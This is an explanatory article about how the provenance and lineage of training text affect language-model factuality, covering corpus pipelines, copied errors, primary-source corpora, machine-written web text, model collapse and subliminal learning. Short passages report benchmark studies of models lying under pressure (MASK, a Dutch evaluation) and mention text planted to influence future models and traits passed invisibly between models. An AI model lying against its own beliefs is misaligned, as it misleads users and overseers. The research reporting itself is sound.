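# Provenance and lineage of training text and the reliability of language models

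## What provenance and lineage mean for training text

A large language model learns from a corpus, a body of text that now contains trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model predicts each token in the corpus from the ones before it, and a program adjusts the model to make the correct token more likely. Developers then fine-tune the model on smaller, selected sets of text. Most of what the model can state about the world comes from the corpus, and much of the corpus repeats other sources. Newspapers report studies, encyclopedias summarize newspapers, websites repost both, and language models rewrite text from all of these sources.

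*Provenance* is the record of who wrote or published a text, when, and how it was collected. *Lineage* is the chain of copying, editing, translation and filtering between a source and the text a model trains on. The practical question is whether developers who know and control both produce more accurate and more honest models.

*Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 publications, separates origin from transformation in the same way and notes that people often treat "provenance" and "lineage" as synonyms. RAND's *Data Provenance* quotes an IBM definition that includes the transformations in provenance. The survey also distinguishes levels, from the open web through datasets and documents down to sentences and tokens. These levels matter in practice because a developer may know exactly which dataset a sentence came from but not who wrote it.

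### How a corpus is assembled

Most public corpora start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly archives billions of web pages. Its pages make up 85.3 percent of Dolma, an open pretraining corpus, according to *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026). Companies with proprietary models usually disclose little beyond the corpus's size, its main sources and its collection cutoff date, so the detailed accounts come from open projects.

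*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), gives one of the fullest accounts of the lineage of training text. AI2 began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl. A program extracted the main text from each page's HTML. Filters then removed spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repeated phrases, and pages in languages other than English, which left 38.8 billion documents. Deduplication, the removal of repeated or nearly repeated text, cut these to 9.7 billion. Classifiers sorted the remaining pages into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality. AI2 left out low-scoring pages, allowed the best ones to repeat up to seven times, and added academic PDFs, code, mathematics and encyclopedia articles. Web pages supply 76.1 percent of the final 5.93 trillion tokens, academic PDFs 13.6 percent,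 and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04 percent.

The raw crawl contains a lot of repetition. AI2's search for exact copies marked 67 percent of the filtered documents as duplicates. *CuraWeb* (2026), which ran this step before most of its filtering, kept only 41.4 billion of 184.9 billion documents. These counts overstate copying between publishers because a crawler that visits the same page in several years stores it several times. They also leave out some real copying, since an exact match misses any copy with even one changed word.

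Training text loses information about its source as it is processed, much of it during text extraction. Common Crawl distributes its archive as separate sets of files for full pages with their server headers, for metadata and links, and for body text alone (*Web Archiving File Formats Explained*, 2024). Extraction usually drops publication dates. *CORTEX* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared its own pipeline with those of four well-known web corpora (FineWeb, DCLM, C4 and Nemotron-CC) and found that none of the four extracted such metadata. Gan and colleagues recovered dates with an existing tool, Trafilatura, which FineWeb's builders also used to extract text.

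Training text often loses its links and layout too. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026) attributes the flat text of older web corpora to an accident of tooling, in which quality filters and default settings removed the markup and nobody recorded a decision to remove it. This matters for provenance because a link is often the only pointer from a copy to its source, and an indented quotation without its markup can look like the page author's own words.

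The *FineWeb Datasheet* includes a sample record for a peanut butter and jam crème brûlée from a British recipe site. The record contains the web address, the date of the crawl (15 October 2021) and the path to the raw file. It has no field for the author or the date of writing. An auditor who wanted either would have to look for it in the raw file.

Deduplication removes another kind of evidence. AI2 kept only the most recently crawled document from each group of near-copies, even though it might not be the original, and discarded the number of copies. It also stripped references to web addresses from its academic PDFs. By contrast, Hugging Face, the company that also released FineWeb, stores a duplicate count and the size of the near-copy group with each document in FinePDFs, a corpus of text from PDF files. If earlier builders did not keep such records, later builders who reuse their corpora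 lack them too. SomaliWeb pools two older web corpora with Wikipedia, and *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) lists the demographics of the original authors as "not recoverable".

Even the provenance information that survives in the files seldom reaches the model. Many corpora keep the web address of each page, but ordinary pretraining uses only the text. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) point out in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* that a meme about Apple's Tim Cook and a biography of him therefore enter training as equivalent samples.

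### Originals and copies

A primary source is the text in which a claim, finding or record first appears, and a derivative copy takes its content from another text. The terms apply to individual claims, and a single document usually contains both kinds. A newspaper article on a drug trial is a primary source for its reporter's interview with a patient but derivative for the trial's results. The trial paper is the primary source for those results, but the disease statistics in its introduction come from other texts. Sorting whole websites into primary and derivative will therefore mislabel many sentences in both categories.

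Copies also differ in how closely they match the original. A verbatim copy repeats it character for character, as when a website reposts a press release. A near-verbatim copy changes a header, a date or a few words. A paraphrase puts the same content in new wording. A summary leaves some of the content out. A translation puts the content into another language, where a technical term may have no exact match. Deduplication is good at finding verbatim and near-verbatim copies but generally misses the others.

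A machine rewrite can take any of these forms. It differs in having a second line of descent, through the language model that wrote it. The model may add claims from its own training text, which whoever publishes the rewrite usually cannot inspect. Hohensinner and colleagues warn that this adds a second layer of uncertainty about unknown sources.

### One statistic on four pages

This example is invented, including the place and every number. The statistics office of a town called Norvale surveys 250 households about heating, and other sources repeat the result.

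| Page | Wording | What this step drops |
|---|---|---|
| Official report, March 2021 | "In winter 2020–21, 12 percent of surveyed households had no heating for a week or more (margin of error: 4 points)." | |
| News story, the next day | "Twelve percent of Norvale homes went without heating this winter, official figures show." | The margin of error, the sample and the "week or more" |
| Blog post, 2023 | "One in eight Norvale homes can't afford heating." | The date, and the difference between having no heating and being unable to pay for it |
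| Machine rewrite, 2025 | "Studies show that about one in eight households cannot afford to heat their homes." | The town and any trace of the source |

In September 2021 the office discovers that it entered some replies twice, and it corrects the figure on its own page to 9 percent. The newspaper doesn't update its story. The blogger later takes the figure from the newspaper, and the language model takes it from the blog, so both repeat the error. A crawler that fetched the report before the correction has four pages with the wrong figure, while one that fetched it afterwards has one page with the right figure and three with the wrong one. The four pages are on different websites and share almost no wording, so deduplication keeps them all, and a single survey of 250 households looks like four independent sources.

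Something similar happens with real claims. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models on Facebook posts that inflated the number of arrests during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The models stated that police had arrested people for arson even when they no longer reproduced the inflated number. Misleading wording about arrests had this effect even when the researchers kept the count in the training text at 24, so checking only the figure would have missed the problem.

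*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) comes close to testing whether a model treats copies of a text as independent sources. Thirteen models were given two conflicting tables about a fictional person or thing, one from a government body and one from a social media user. The models favored the government's version, but repeating the same user's table reversed this, shifting the preference score by an average of 30 points. The shift was 34 points when two different users each had a table, but only 6 when two users' names appeared above a single table. Repeated text evidently mattered much more than the number of people behind it. However, these tables were in the prompt, and copies in the training text may work differently.

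### Factuality, calibration and honesty

"Reliable" covers at least three properties of a model, and a change of sources may move one and leave the others alone.

Factuality is how often the model's statements about the world are true. The correct figure for that winter in Norvale is 9 percent, so a model that answers 12 percent is wrong.

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) defines calibration as whether a model's confidence scores predict correctness. If a well-calibrated model gives a hundred answers with 70 percent confidence in each, about seventy should be right. A model that answers few questions correctly can still be well calibrated if its confidence is low.

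A model is honest if it states what its internal information supports, including that it does not know. A model that learned only from the copies and answers 12 percent is wrong but honest. If its internal information supports 9 percent and it answers 12 because the user plainly hopes for a high number, it is dishonest. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguishes dishonesty from incompetence in this way. It adds that honesty has no working definition where researchers cannot tell what, if anything, the model assesses as true.

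*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy. Testers pressure a model to lie, elicit its belief with a separate prompt, and count a lie when the statement made under pressure contradicts that belief. They measure accuracy by comparing the belief with the truth. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of models for Dutch government use, found a sharper split. GPT-5 had the best factuality score, 0.76, but the worst honesty score, 0.14, while the older GPT-4o scored 0.43 on honesty. Better sources could plausibly also make a model more accurate without making it more honest. They could also harm calibration if the model's confidence rose faster than its accuracy.

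### Two things called contamination

Researchers use "contamination" for two problems. Benchmark contamination is the presence of test questions, or close versions of them, in the training text. It makes the test score unreliable, because a model can score well from memory without doing any better on new questions. The other problem is machine-written text in the corpus, whether included by accident or on purpose. This can change what the model learns, for example by passing on another model's errors, but the test may still be valid. A corpus can have either problem alone, or both if it includes test questions that a language model has reworded.

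### Three hypotheses

The case for controlling provenance rests on three premises: originals contain fewer errors than copies, copies distort how often a claim appears in the training text, and models can learn which sources are reliable. Any one of these could be true even if the others are false.

The claim about errors is less obvious than the Norvale example makes it look. Each step in that example lost something, but the original was also wrong until the office corrected it, and a careful journalist sometimes catches a mistake in a study. A fair test would train otherwise identical models on originals and on copies, with the two sets matched for topic, length and style. Without this matching, a gain might come from better prose or a different choice of subjects.

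The claim about frequency concerns exposures, the occurrences of a fact during training in whatever wording. True claims get copied as well as false ones, so repetition alone need not do harm. The worry is that copying gives one mistake the weight of many independent observations. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, and gave each model the score

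$$s = \frac{c}{c + w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n}$$

where $c$ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct solution, and $w_1$ to $w_n$ are the probabilities it assigns to all the wrong ones that the error generator could have produced. A model that simply matched the frequencies in its training text would score 50 percent. Against random errors, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0 percent. Against errors that all followed one false rule it scored 48.8 percent, which amounts to no preference for the truth. Copied mistakes look more like the consistent errors, because every copy has the same wrong value, whereas independent mistakes scatter. The analogy is loose: Krestnikov's false rules ran through whole classes of problems, and one variant with a single false rule still favored the correct answer slightly, at 55.6 percent. Popular misconceptions may be a more familiar case.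 On TruthfulQA, a test built around them, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* notes that larger models can do worse because they learn the misconceptions more effectively.

The idea that models can learn which sources to trust comes in large part from Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They fine-tuned a model on definitions tagged with one of two random strings. One string marked definitions that always agreed with the rest of the training data, and the other marked definitions that never did. In a second round, with new definitions, the model learned more from those tagged with the reliable string, by a small but statistically significant margin.

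*Believe It or Not* (2025) describes an experiment in which synthetic documents opened with plain warnings that their contents were false. Few false web pages carry such clear warnings. Models easily recognized the warnings when asked whether the documents were trustworthy. Fine-tuning on the documents still raised the models' belief in the contents, though the warnings weakened the effect.

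## Choosing between primary sources and web copies

A developer can fill a corpus mostly with filtered web pages, as AI2 did for Olmo 3, or collect books, journal articles, statutes and official records. Web pages are recent and easy to collect, but many are derivative copies. Books and records include more originals, but also more scanning errors and old text. Several groups have built large corpora from such material, mainly to avoid copyright problems, and have tested models trained on them. Their results bear only indirectly on whether originals make a model more truthful, because the groups weren't trying to find that out.

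### What each kind of source offers

Curated collections and web crawls overlap very little. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov et al., 2026) describes two trillion tokens of text that is out of copyright or openly licensed, including government records, scientific papers and digitized books. In the top 1,000 web domains in FineWeb, less than 2 percent of pages overlapped with this corpus. Even when both include the same scientific paper, a crawler usually picks up the web page with the abstract, while Langlais and colleagues collected the full PDF. A model trained only on the abstract may learn a drug trial's main result but not how many patients dropped out.

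Primary sources also lack some material that is common on the web. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) assembled *The Common Pile v0.1*, eight terabytes of openly licensed and public-domain text from 30 sources, including patents, court decisions, British parliamentary debates and biomedical papers. It contains little text from personal blogs and tutorials or about hobbies and sports, and official records rarely explain household tasks such as getting candle wax out of a carpet.

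Originals keep details that copies drop, but they can be badly out of date. A medical textbook from 1890 is a primary source for what its author believed, and a repealed statute is one for a law that no longer applies. Without a date beside the text, a model has little to distinguish either from current knowledge. Corpus builders seldom check a source's claims and mostly judge it by how well a model trained on it does on tests.

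Copyright makes the age problem worse for books. When Kandpal and colleagues collected their text in late 2024, the US public domain covered books published before 1929. The historical books and periodicals in Common Corpus are at least 80 years old. The problem is smaller for journals and official records, because many journals publish new papers under open licenses and US federal documents are in the public domain from the start.

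Scanning is also expensive, whereas Common Crawl gives away its archive of web pages. The commentary blog SmarterArticles (2026), in *Cut Apart for AI Training*, puts commercial scanning prices at roughly ten cents to £1.50 a page. At ten cents, scanning a million 300-page books would cost $30 million, on top of the price of the books.

Scanning also adds errors. Optical character recognition (OCR) software, which turns page images into text, often misreads old type. Kandpal and colleagues remove documents whose words are too rare in a large reference corpus, since a garbled word such as "tbe" seldom occurs there. Together with filters for language and length, this cut their Biodiversity Heritage Library text from 42.4 million documents to 15.1 million. The method misses some of the errors that matter most for facts. If the software turns Norvale's 12 percent into 72 percent, the filter won't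 catch the error because every word in the sentence is still common.

Langlais and colleagues repair scans as well as screening them. Their correction model, OCRonos, is generally faithful to the page, but they acknowledge that it can rewrite badly damaged text. A text rewritten this way still has the provenance of, say, a nineteenth-century book, even though a language model supplied some of the wording. They also replace personal details, such as phone numbers and email addresses, with realistic invented ones, which protects privacy but puts false details into authentic records. Kandpal and colleagues avoid this problem by using visible placeholders.

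Licenses need checking too, because people often repost copyrighted works under licenses they have no right to grant. For this reason, Kandpal and colleagues left out both OpenAlex, which catalogs scientific papers, and a collection of YouTube transcripts. Common Corpus includes material from both. Checking a license carefully forces a dataset builder to find out who published the text. But the license is a poor guide to whether the text is original, since Wikipedia is openly licensed and almost entirely derivative, and many journals publish primary research under restrictive licenses.

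### Comparisons of whole corpora

The 2023 RefinedWeb paper reported that models trained only on filtered and deduplicated web pages beat models trained on curated mixtures. Many developers had assumed that a good corpus needed books, papers and encyclopedias. Later comparisons support the finding for average scores but not for tests of academic knowledge.

In one of the cleaner comparisons, Kandpal and colleagues trained identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each of seven corpora. The Comma dataset is their filtered and reweighted version of the Common Pile. The Pile is an older mixture of 22 curated and web sources, and OSCAR is a lightly filtered web corpus. ARC consists of school science questions, MMLU covers academic and professional subjects, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. The last column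 is the average score on these three tests and four others.

| Training corpus | ARC | MMLU | HellaSwag | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma dataset | 38.0 | 29.5 | 39.9 | 40.8 |
| Common Corpus | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.6 | 37.6 |
| The Pile | 37.0 | 27.8 | 35.8 | 39.6 |
| OSCAR | 35.4 | 27.6 | 40.8 | 40.9 |
| FineWeb | 38.0 | 29.1 | 48.2 | 43.7 |

FineWeb has the best average, but more than three quarters of its lead over the Comma dataset comes from HellaSwag and PIQA (a test of physical common sense). The two datasets are level on ARC. The Comma dataset is 0.4 points ahead on MMLU, but this means little because guessing among four options gives 25 percent and no model in the comparison reached 30.

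To decide how often to repeat each source in the Comma dataset, Kandpal and colleagues trained a small model on each source that was large enough and gave more weight to sources whose models scored well on a group of tests. This is a sensible way to build a corpus, but they later used the same tests to compare corpora, which favors the Comma dataset.

Scientific papers from a collection called peS2o appear six times each and supply 27 percent of the training tokens. The model trained on only a quarter of the available text from patents, US government publications, and digitized books from the Library of Congress and the Biodiversity Heritage Library. Much of the text whose weight was lowered because of the tests was primary material. But school science questions don't test knowledge of what a patent claims or what a congressional committee heard, so a low score on them doesn't show that a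 source is inaccurate. Kandpal and colleagues repeated Britain's parliamentary record the full six times because they assumed that their smaller sources were of high quality.

Comma v0.1-1T, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on one trillion tokens, scored 42.4 on MMLU. Meta's first LLaMA model, with the same size and token budget, scored 34.8, and StableLM scored 45.2. On HellaSwag, Comma scored 62.6 and LLaMA scored 76.2. A second Comma model of the same size, trained on two trillion tokens, scored 49.8 on MMLU, ahead of Llama 2 at 45.8 and DeepSeekLLM at 48.5. Reaching two trillion tokens required going through the same mixture twice, with up to 16 passes over some sources. This model scored 45.8 on the harder ARC questions, compared with 52.8 for the one-trillion-token model. The two runs also differed in batch size and learning rate, so repetition may not be the cause.

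These comparisons are less controlled than the one at 1.7 billion parameters, because each company used its own training code and settings. They still show that a corpus with little ordinary web text can produce a model about as knowledgeable as its contemporaries. The quantity of training text mattered far more, though. Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, scored 77.0 on MMLU.

Langlais and colleagues trained a model with 350 million parameters on about one trillion tokens, and one with 1.2 billion parameters on the whole of Common Corpus plus three passes over a filtered subset. The larger model scored 0.797 on a multilingual grammar test, almost the same as Google's Gemma 3 1B at 0.799. On choosing the right ending for a story, it scored 0.526 against Gemma's 0.594, where guessing gives 0.5. They report no test of factual knowledge. The nearest substitute is the 27.0 on MMLU in the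 table above, but Common Corpus contains much less English than the Common Pile, which probably lowered its score on that English test.

*MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025) sorts a corpus of 211 billion tokens into three tiers. Tier 1 is text that has an explicit open license or is in the public domain, including Wikipedia, scientific papers and synthetic text from permissively licensed models. Tier 2 is mostly code from repositories with permissive licenses. Tier 3 is government text, some of it without an explicit license. The tiers rank text by legal risk, and a ranking by closeness to the source would probably put official notices near the top and move Wikipedia and the synthetic text down.

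Researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens from each of several corpora, using the same architecture and settings. The model trained on MixtureVitae clearly beat those trained on the Comma dataset and Common Corpus on the average of ten tests, and came close to those trained on the best web corpora. On MMLU, most of the other models stayed near chance. Only the one trained on Nemotron-CC-HQ, which combines web and synthetic text, overtook the MixtureVitae model, after about 260 billion tokens.

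The gains seem to have little to do with original sources. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, a model trained on MixtureVitae scored 0.53 and one trained on the Comma dataset scored 0.06. In a smaller experiment with 100 billion tokens, removing the instruction and mathematics data cut MixtureVitae's score from 0.47 to 0.03, while removing the web text cut it only to 0.41. The instruction and mathematics data includes GSM8K's own training questions and large sets of machine-written exercises with worked solutions. Nguyen and colleagues checked for leaked test questions and found that removing them left the score about the same. Training on similar problems is legitimate, but the resulting gains don't show whether books or web pages make better training text.

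### When publishers opt out

Crawlers are also losing access to original sources on the web. Langlais and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Shayne Longpre and colleagues that terms of service now restrict crawling for 45 percent of C4, an older web corpus, and that 5 percent is fully blocked. Restrictions are more common among the best-maintained sources. If a newspaper blocks crawlers but the sites that copy it do not, a crawler that respects the restrictions will collect only the copies.

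These percentages measure how much text is off limits, not how much worse a model becomes without it. The openly licensed corpora resemble an extreme case, since they leave out nearly every page without clear permission. In Kandpal and colleagues' comparison, the loss was mainly in everyday common sense. But they replaced the missing pages with papers and records that an ordinary crawl lacks, so their result may understate the loss for a developer who simply drops the blocked sites. The loss could also be concentrated in subjects where a few publishers hold most of the primary literature, which an average over general tests would hide.

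### Genuine documents against a model's own text

The closest direct test is a fine-tuning study, *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), which compares training on genuine documents with training on text the model itself generated. The study used three models with about 7 billion parameters (Mistral, Gemma and Llama 2) and covered three subjects: biographies, plots of books and films, and medical terms. The genuine documents, called "gold" in the paper, came from Wikipedia.

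For the generated text, the researchers asked each model ten times to write about each person, work or term. They split the responses into single claims and selected claims in different ways. An external filter kept a claim if the matching Wikipedia page supported it. An internal filter used a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether a claim is true. A random filter, used as a control, kept claims regardless of truth. Another language model then joined the surviving claims into new documents, with the number of claims held equal across the main conditions. Each fine-tuned model then wrote about subjects it had not seen in fine-tuning, and the researchers checked its claims against Wikipedia.

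The figures for Mistral are the percentages of claims that Wikipedia did not support, so lower is better.

| Fine-tuning text | Biographies | Plots | Medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4 | 86.4 | 65.4 |
| Wikipedia | 45.1 | 65.6 | 43.2 |
| Wikipedia, internal filter | 33.1 | 35.2 | 35.9 |
| Generated, random filter | 46.6 | 47.9 | 58.9 |
| Generated, external filter | 30.5 | 32.5 | 39.1 |
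| Generated, internal filter | 23.4 | 29.1 | 31.2 |

Generated text with the internal filter gave the best results for all three models and all three subjects. Training on Wikipedia text sometimes made results worse. The share of Llama 2's claims that had support fell from 47.4 to 25.8 percent after it was trained on Wikipedia's plot summaries. Even the randomly filtered text, which nobody had checked for truth, beat Wikipedia in six of the nine combinations of model and subject, though not always by a clear margin.

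The tuned models improved on the untuned ones partly by writing less. Training on the winning text cut Mistral's biographies from about 63 claims to about 10 and raised its refusal rate from 1 percent to about 29 percent. But the models trained on Wikipedia became similarly brief, so brevity doesn't explain why they did worse.

The more accurate text produced the less accurate model, which complicates a simple preference for originals. The internal filter also let through more false claims than the check against Wikipedia did, yet gave better results. The researchers suggest that Wikipedia contains many facts the model never learned well in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on them may teach it to make confident statements about things it does not know, including new subjects. Consistent with this, the internal filter generally helped most on people and works that are rare in a large web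 corpus, and applying it to the Wikipedia text also helped.

The experiment is weaker evidence against originals than it first appears. Wikipedia is a derivative source, and the researchers had a language model reassemble its claims, so no model in the study trained on a primary source in its original wording. The researchers also kept the first claims on each Wikipedia page but the highest-scoring claims from the filtered generated text. Fine-tuning a model on its own text can only help it express facts it has already learned, so a model that had learned nothing about Norvale's heating survey would have nothing true to generate about it. A true and well-sourced document can be the wrong thing for a builder to add late in training, but pretraining, where the model picks up most of its facts, could still benefit from originals.

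### Buying printed books

Some companies consider printed books worth a great deal of money. In early 2024 Anthropic stepped up an effort, code-named Project Panama, to "destructively scan all the books in the world", in the words of an internal planning document. The Washington Post reported this in January 2026 from newly unsealed court records, and *Inside an AI Start-Up's Plan to Scan and Dispose of Millions* (Price, 2026) reproduces the opening of its article. According to Post Reports, the newspaper's podcast, the filings show that Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars to buy potentially millions of books, slice off their spines and scan the pages.

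A federal judge ruled in June 2025 that scanning lawfully purchased books in this way was fair use. According to SmarterArticles, it mattered to the ruling that the digital copy replaced the paper one. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors was over pirated books it had downloaded. Provenance therefore made a large legal difference even where the text was identical.

By July 2026 there was a market for printed books as training text. Toohey (2026), in *AI companies are buying up old books*, summarizes a 404 Media investigation into ISBNdb, a book-database company that offers AI developers scans of 1,000 to a million books. ISBNdb markets print from before 2022 as free of machine-written text. The News International's *AI companies quietly source printed books for model training* (2026) reports that in the same month an organization called 2077AI asked a Dutch antiquarian bookseller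 for more than 3,000 titles, to be shipped to China. SmarterArticles, citing Fortune, adds that most of the titles were academic books from 2020 and 2021. A buyer looking for recent scholarship in print would choose much the same list as one avoiding machine-written text.

Other purchases are harder to interpret. *Why tech companies are buying up tons of rare old books*, an NPR interview by Ryan, Summers and Yu (2026), discusses a shipment of rare books that 404 Media traced to an Amazon warehouse for AI training. In December the New York Times reported mass orders for obscure titles in several countries. Many of those buyers are unidentified, and booksellers only suspect a link to AI, according to Inquisitr's *Used booksellers see mass orders for obscure titles as AI training suspected* (2026).

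Coverage of the Anthropic story is a small example of the copying problem. SmarterArticles describes how dozens of outlets rewrote the story within three days in July, many of them working from one another. As it spread, the story merged with a rumor, which had almost no verifiable sourcing, that companies were shredding the last surviving copies of eighteenth-century books.

Spending on this scale shows that companies expect books to help, but finding out whether the books made any model more accurate would take a comparison between a model trained with them and one trained without. ISBNdb promises its customers strict confidentiality, so outsiders may never see such results. Books free of machine-written text can also be wrong. Human authors copied one another's mistakes long before 2022, and a book printed in 2021 cannot include a correction made in 2023.

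### The missing experiment

The Comma dataset and FineWeb differ in topics, writing style, age of the text and number of distinct documents, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of using originals. Their shares of originals also differ, but by an unknown amount, since the Comma dataset contains Wikipedia and online forums as well as court decisions. A matched test would train two models on the same facts with the same number of tokens, using originals for one and copies for the other.

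Researchers could start with several thousand facts that have an identifiable source, such as official statistics, trial results and provisions of law. For each fact, they would collect the original passage and web pages that derive from it. They would train one model on the originals and another on the copies, keeping the background text, training order and number of exposures to each fact the same. Originals tend to be longer, so the researchers would add neutral text to the shorter set to equalize the token counts. They would then ask both models about the facts in new wording and score the answers against the latest corrected record.

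Training two more models would help explain any gap. The first would be trained on accurate rewrites of the originals in the style of the web copies. If it matched the model trained on originals, style would not explain the gap. This control matters because rewriting can itself improve learning, whatever the source. The second would be trained on the web copies with their mistakes corrected. If that closed the gap, the mistakes would be the cause, and a builder could get the benefit by correcting copies instead of finding every original.

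The questions would need to cover details that copies tend to omit. On Norvale's heating survey, a model trained on the news story could give the right percentage but be unable to say that it came from 250 households. If the test covered only the percentage, the two models would score equally. Recording each model's confidence would also help, since training on copies that omit the margin of error might make a model too certain even when its answer is right.

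The experiment need not be prohibitively expensive. Kandpal and colleagues compared corpora by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on each. Models that small score barely above chance on MMLU, so the researchers would have to test the chosen facts directly or continue pretraining a stronger model. If they used a stronger model, they would need facts from after its training cutoff, because it might already have learned older ones from the copies.

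## Screening out machine-written, planted and retracted text

Even after choosing good sources, the builder of a training set has to decide which pages to keep. Most quality filters score a page by its wording, but some unwanted text is hard to recognize that way. A fluent article may come from a language model, a reader's comment may have been written to influence future models, and a journal may have retracted a well-written study. To screen out such text, the builder needs to know where it came from or what happened to it after publication.

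### How much of the web is machine-written

Website owners use language models to write and edit their pages, and crawlers collect these pages along with all the others. The latest large estimate, from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), is based on a sample of 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. In the last snapshot, about 24 percent of pages contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share was near zero before 2022, grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since.

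Other counts are much lower. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2026) found significant signs of machine authorship in 10 percent of 10,000 English pages from July 2026. Visokay and colleagues put the share at 32.8 percent for pages only in English. Both teams used the detector Open Pangram, but Visokay and colleagues corrected for the machine-written pages it misses. On one benchmark it catches about 72 percent of machine-written English text, so this correction alone would raise Pew's figure only to about 14 percent. Pew probably also used a stricter setting, since it flagged about 1 percent of pages from 2021, whereas Visokay and colleagues flagged 4.5 percent of English-only pages from before 2022. A stricter setting would miss more of the pages that a person wrote and a model edited.

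Pew's share rises to over a third among pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The research firm Graphite counted only newly published English articles and found that about half have been mainly machine-written since early 2025, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). A builder who adds new articles to an old corpus can therefore expect a much higher machine-written share than 24 percent among them.

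### Model collapse

Many researchers worry that models trained on the output of earlier models will get worse with each generation, an effect known as model collapse. It starts with sampling. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 10,000 documents, and a model that reproduces such frequencies perfectly writes 10,000 new documents. The probability that none of them contains the fact is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.37$$

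If the next model trains only on the new documents, it cannot learn the missing fact, and neither can any model after it. Over ten such generations, the chance of losing the fact rises to about 84 percent. A fact that appears in one of every 100 documents is almost certain to survive all ten, so rare facts disappear first. Real models also get the frequencies of the remaining material wrong, and each new model learns the previous one's errors as if they were data, so common material eventually drifts as well.

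The best-known experiment is by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned a model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, had it write the training text for the next model, and repeated the process. When the models trained only on generated text, their perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting real text, increased over the generations. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. The decline was minor when the researchers kept a tenth of the original articles in each round.

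Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that, in practice, new web pages add to old ones rather than replace them. They trained small models, with up to about 125 million parameters, on short children's stories. Test error rose when each generation's output replaced the earlier text, but not when the output was added to it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment supports keeping the original text but can't show whether that text has to be human-written.

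A simple case shows why adding text works so much better than replacing it. Suppose each generation estimates an average from a batch of numbers and then produces a new batch scattered around its estimate. Let $v$ be the variance of the error that one batch introduces. If each batch replaces the last, the errors add up, and after $k$ generations the variance is $kv$. If the batches accumulate, batch $k$ makes up only $1/k$ of the pool and moves the estimate by only $1/k$ as much. The variance is then

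$$v\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{k^2}\right) < \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,v \approx 1.64\,v$$

After ten generations the variance is $10v$ with replacement and $1.55v$ with accumulation, even though only a tenth of the accumulated numbers are original.

Theorists still disagree about how much machine-written text is safe, partly because they define collapse differently. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable under full replacement and argues that keeping even 1 percent real data changes the outcome. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a seemingly contrary proof that as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving. Both can be true, because a model's error can stay bounded over many generations and still stop falling as the builder adds more text. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) sets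 a demanding standard, counting a model as collapsed if its error is much larger than it would have been with the same amount of natural text. By that standard, a builder who pads a corpus with machine-written pages could cause a collapse even if each new model is as good as the last.

Average scores can also hide the damage. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on accumulated synthetic data and examined its skills separately on school mathematics problems. Training tended to strengthen the skills the model was already good at and weaken the others. Checking the generated text before training may help. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) identifies conditions under which retraining on text that has passed a verifier improves a model, at least in the short term.

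Adding pages from 2026 to an archive of older ones is much closer to accumulating text than to replacing it, so a general breakdown seems unlikely. Weaker coverage of rare facts is more plausible, and keeping the old crawls is the obvious precaution. Deliberately rewriting good sources is different because the builder knows both the source and the model that rewrote it.

### Traits that pass from one model to another

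Which model generated a text can matter even when the text looks harmless. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait of a teacher model from text that never mentions the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect and published it in *Nature* in 2026.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely follow the original design. They instruct a teacher model to love a particular animal and then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. The researchers then fine-tune a student, a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. Finally, they ask the student 50 differently worded questions, such as what its favorite animal is, and sample 100 answers to each.

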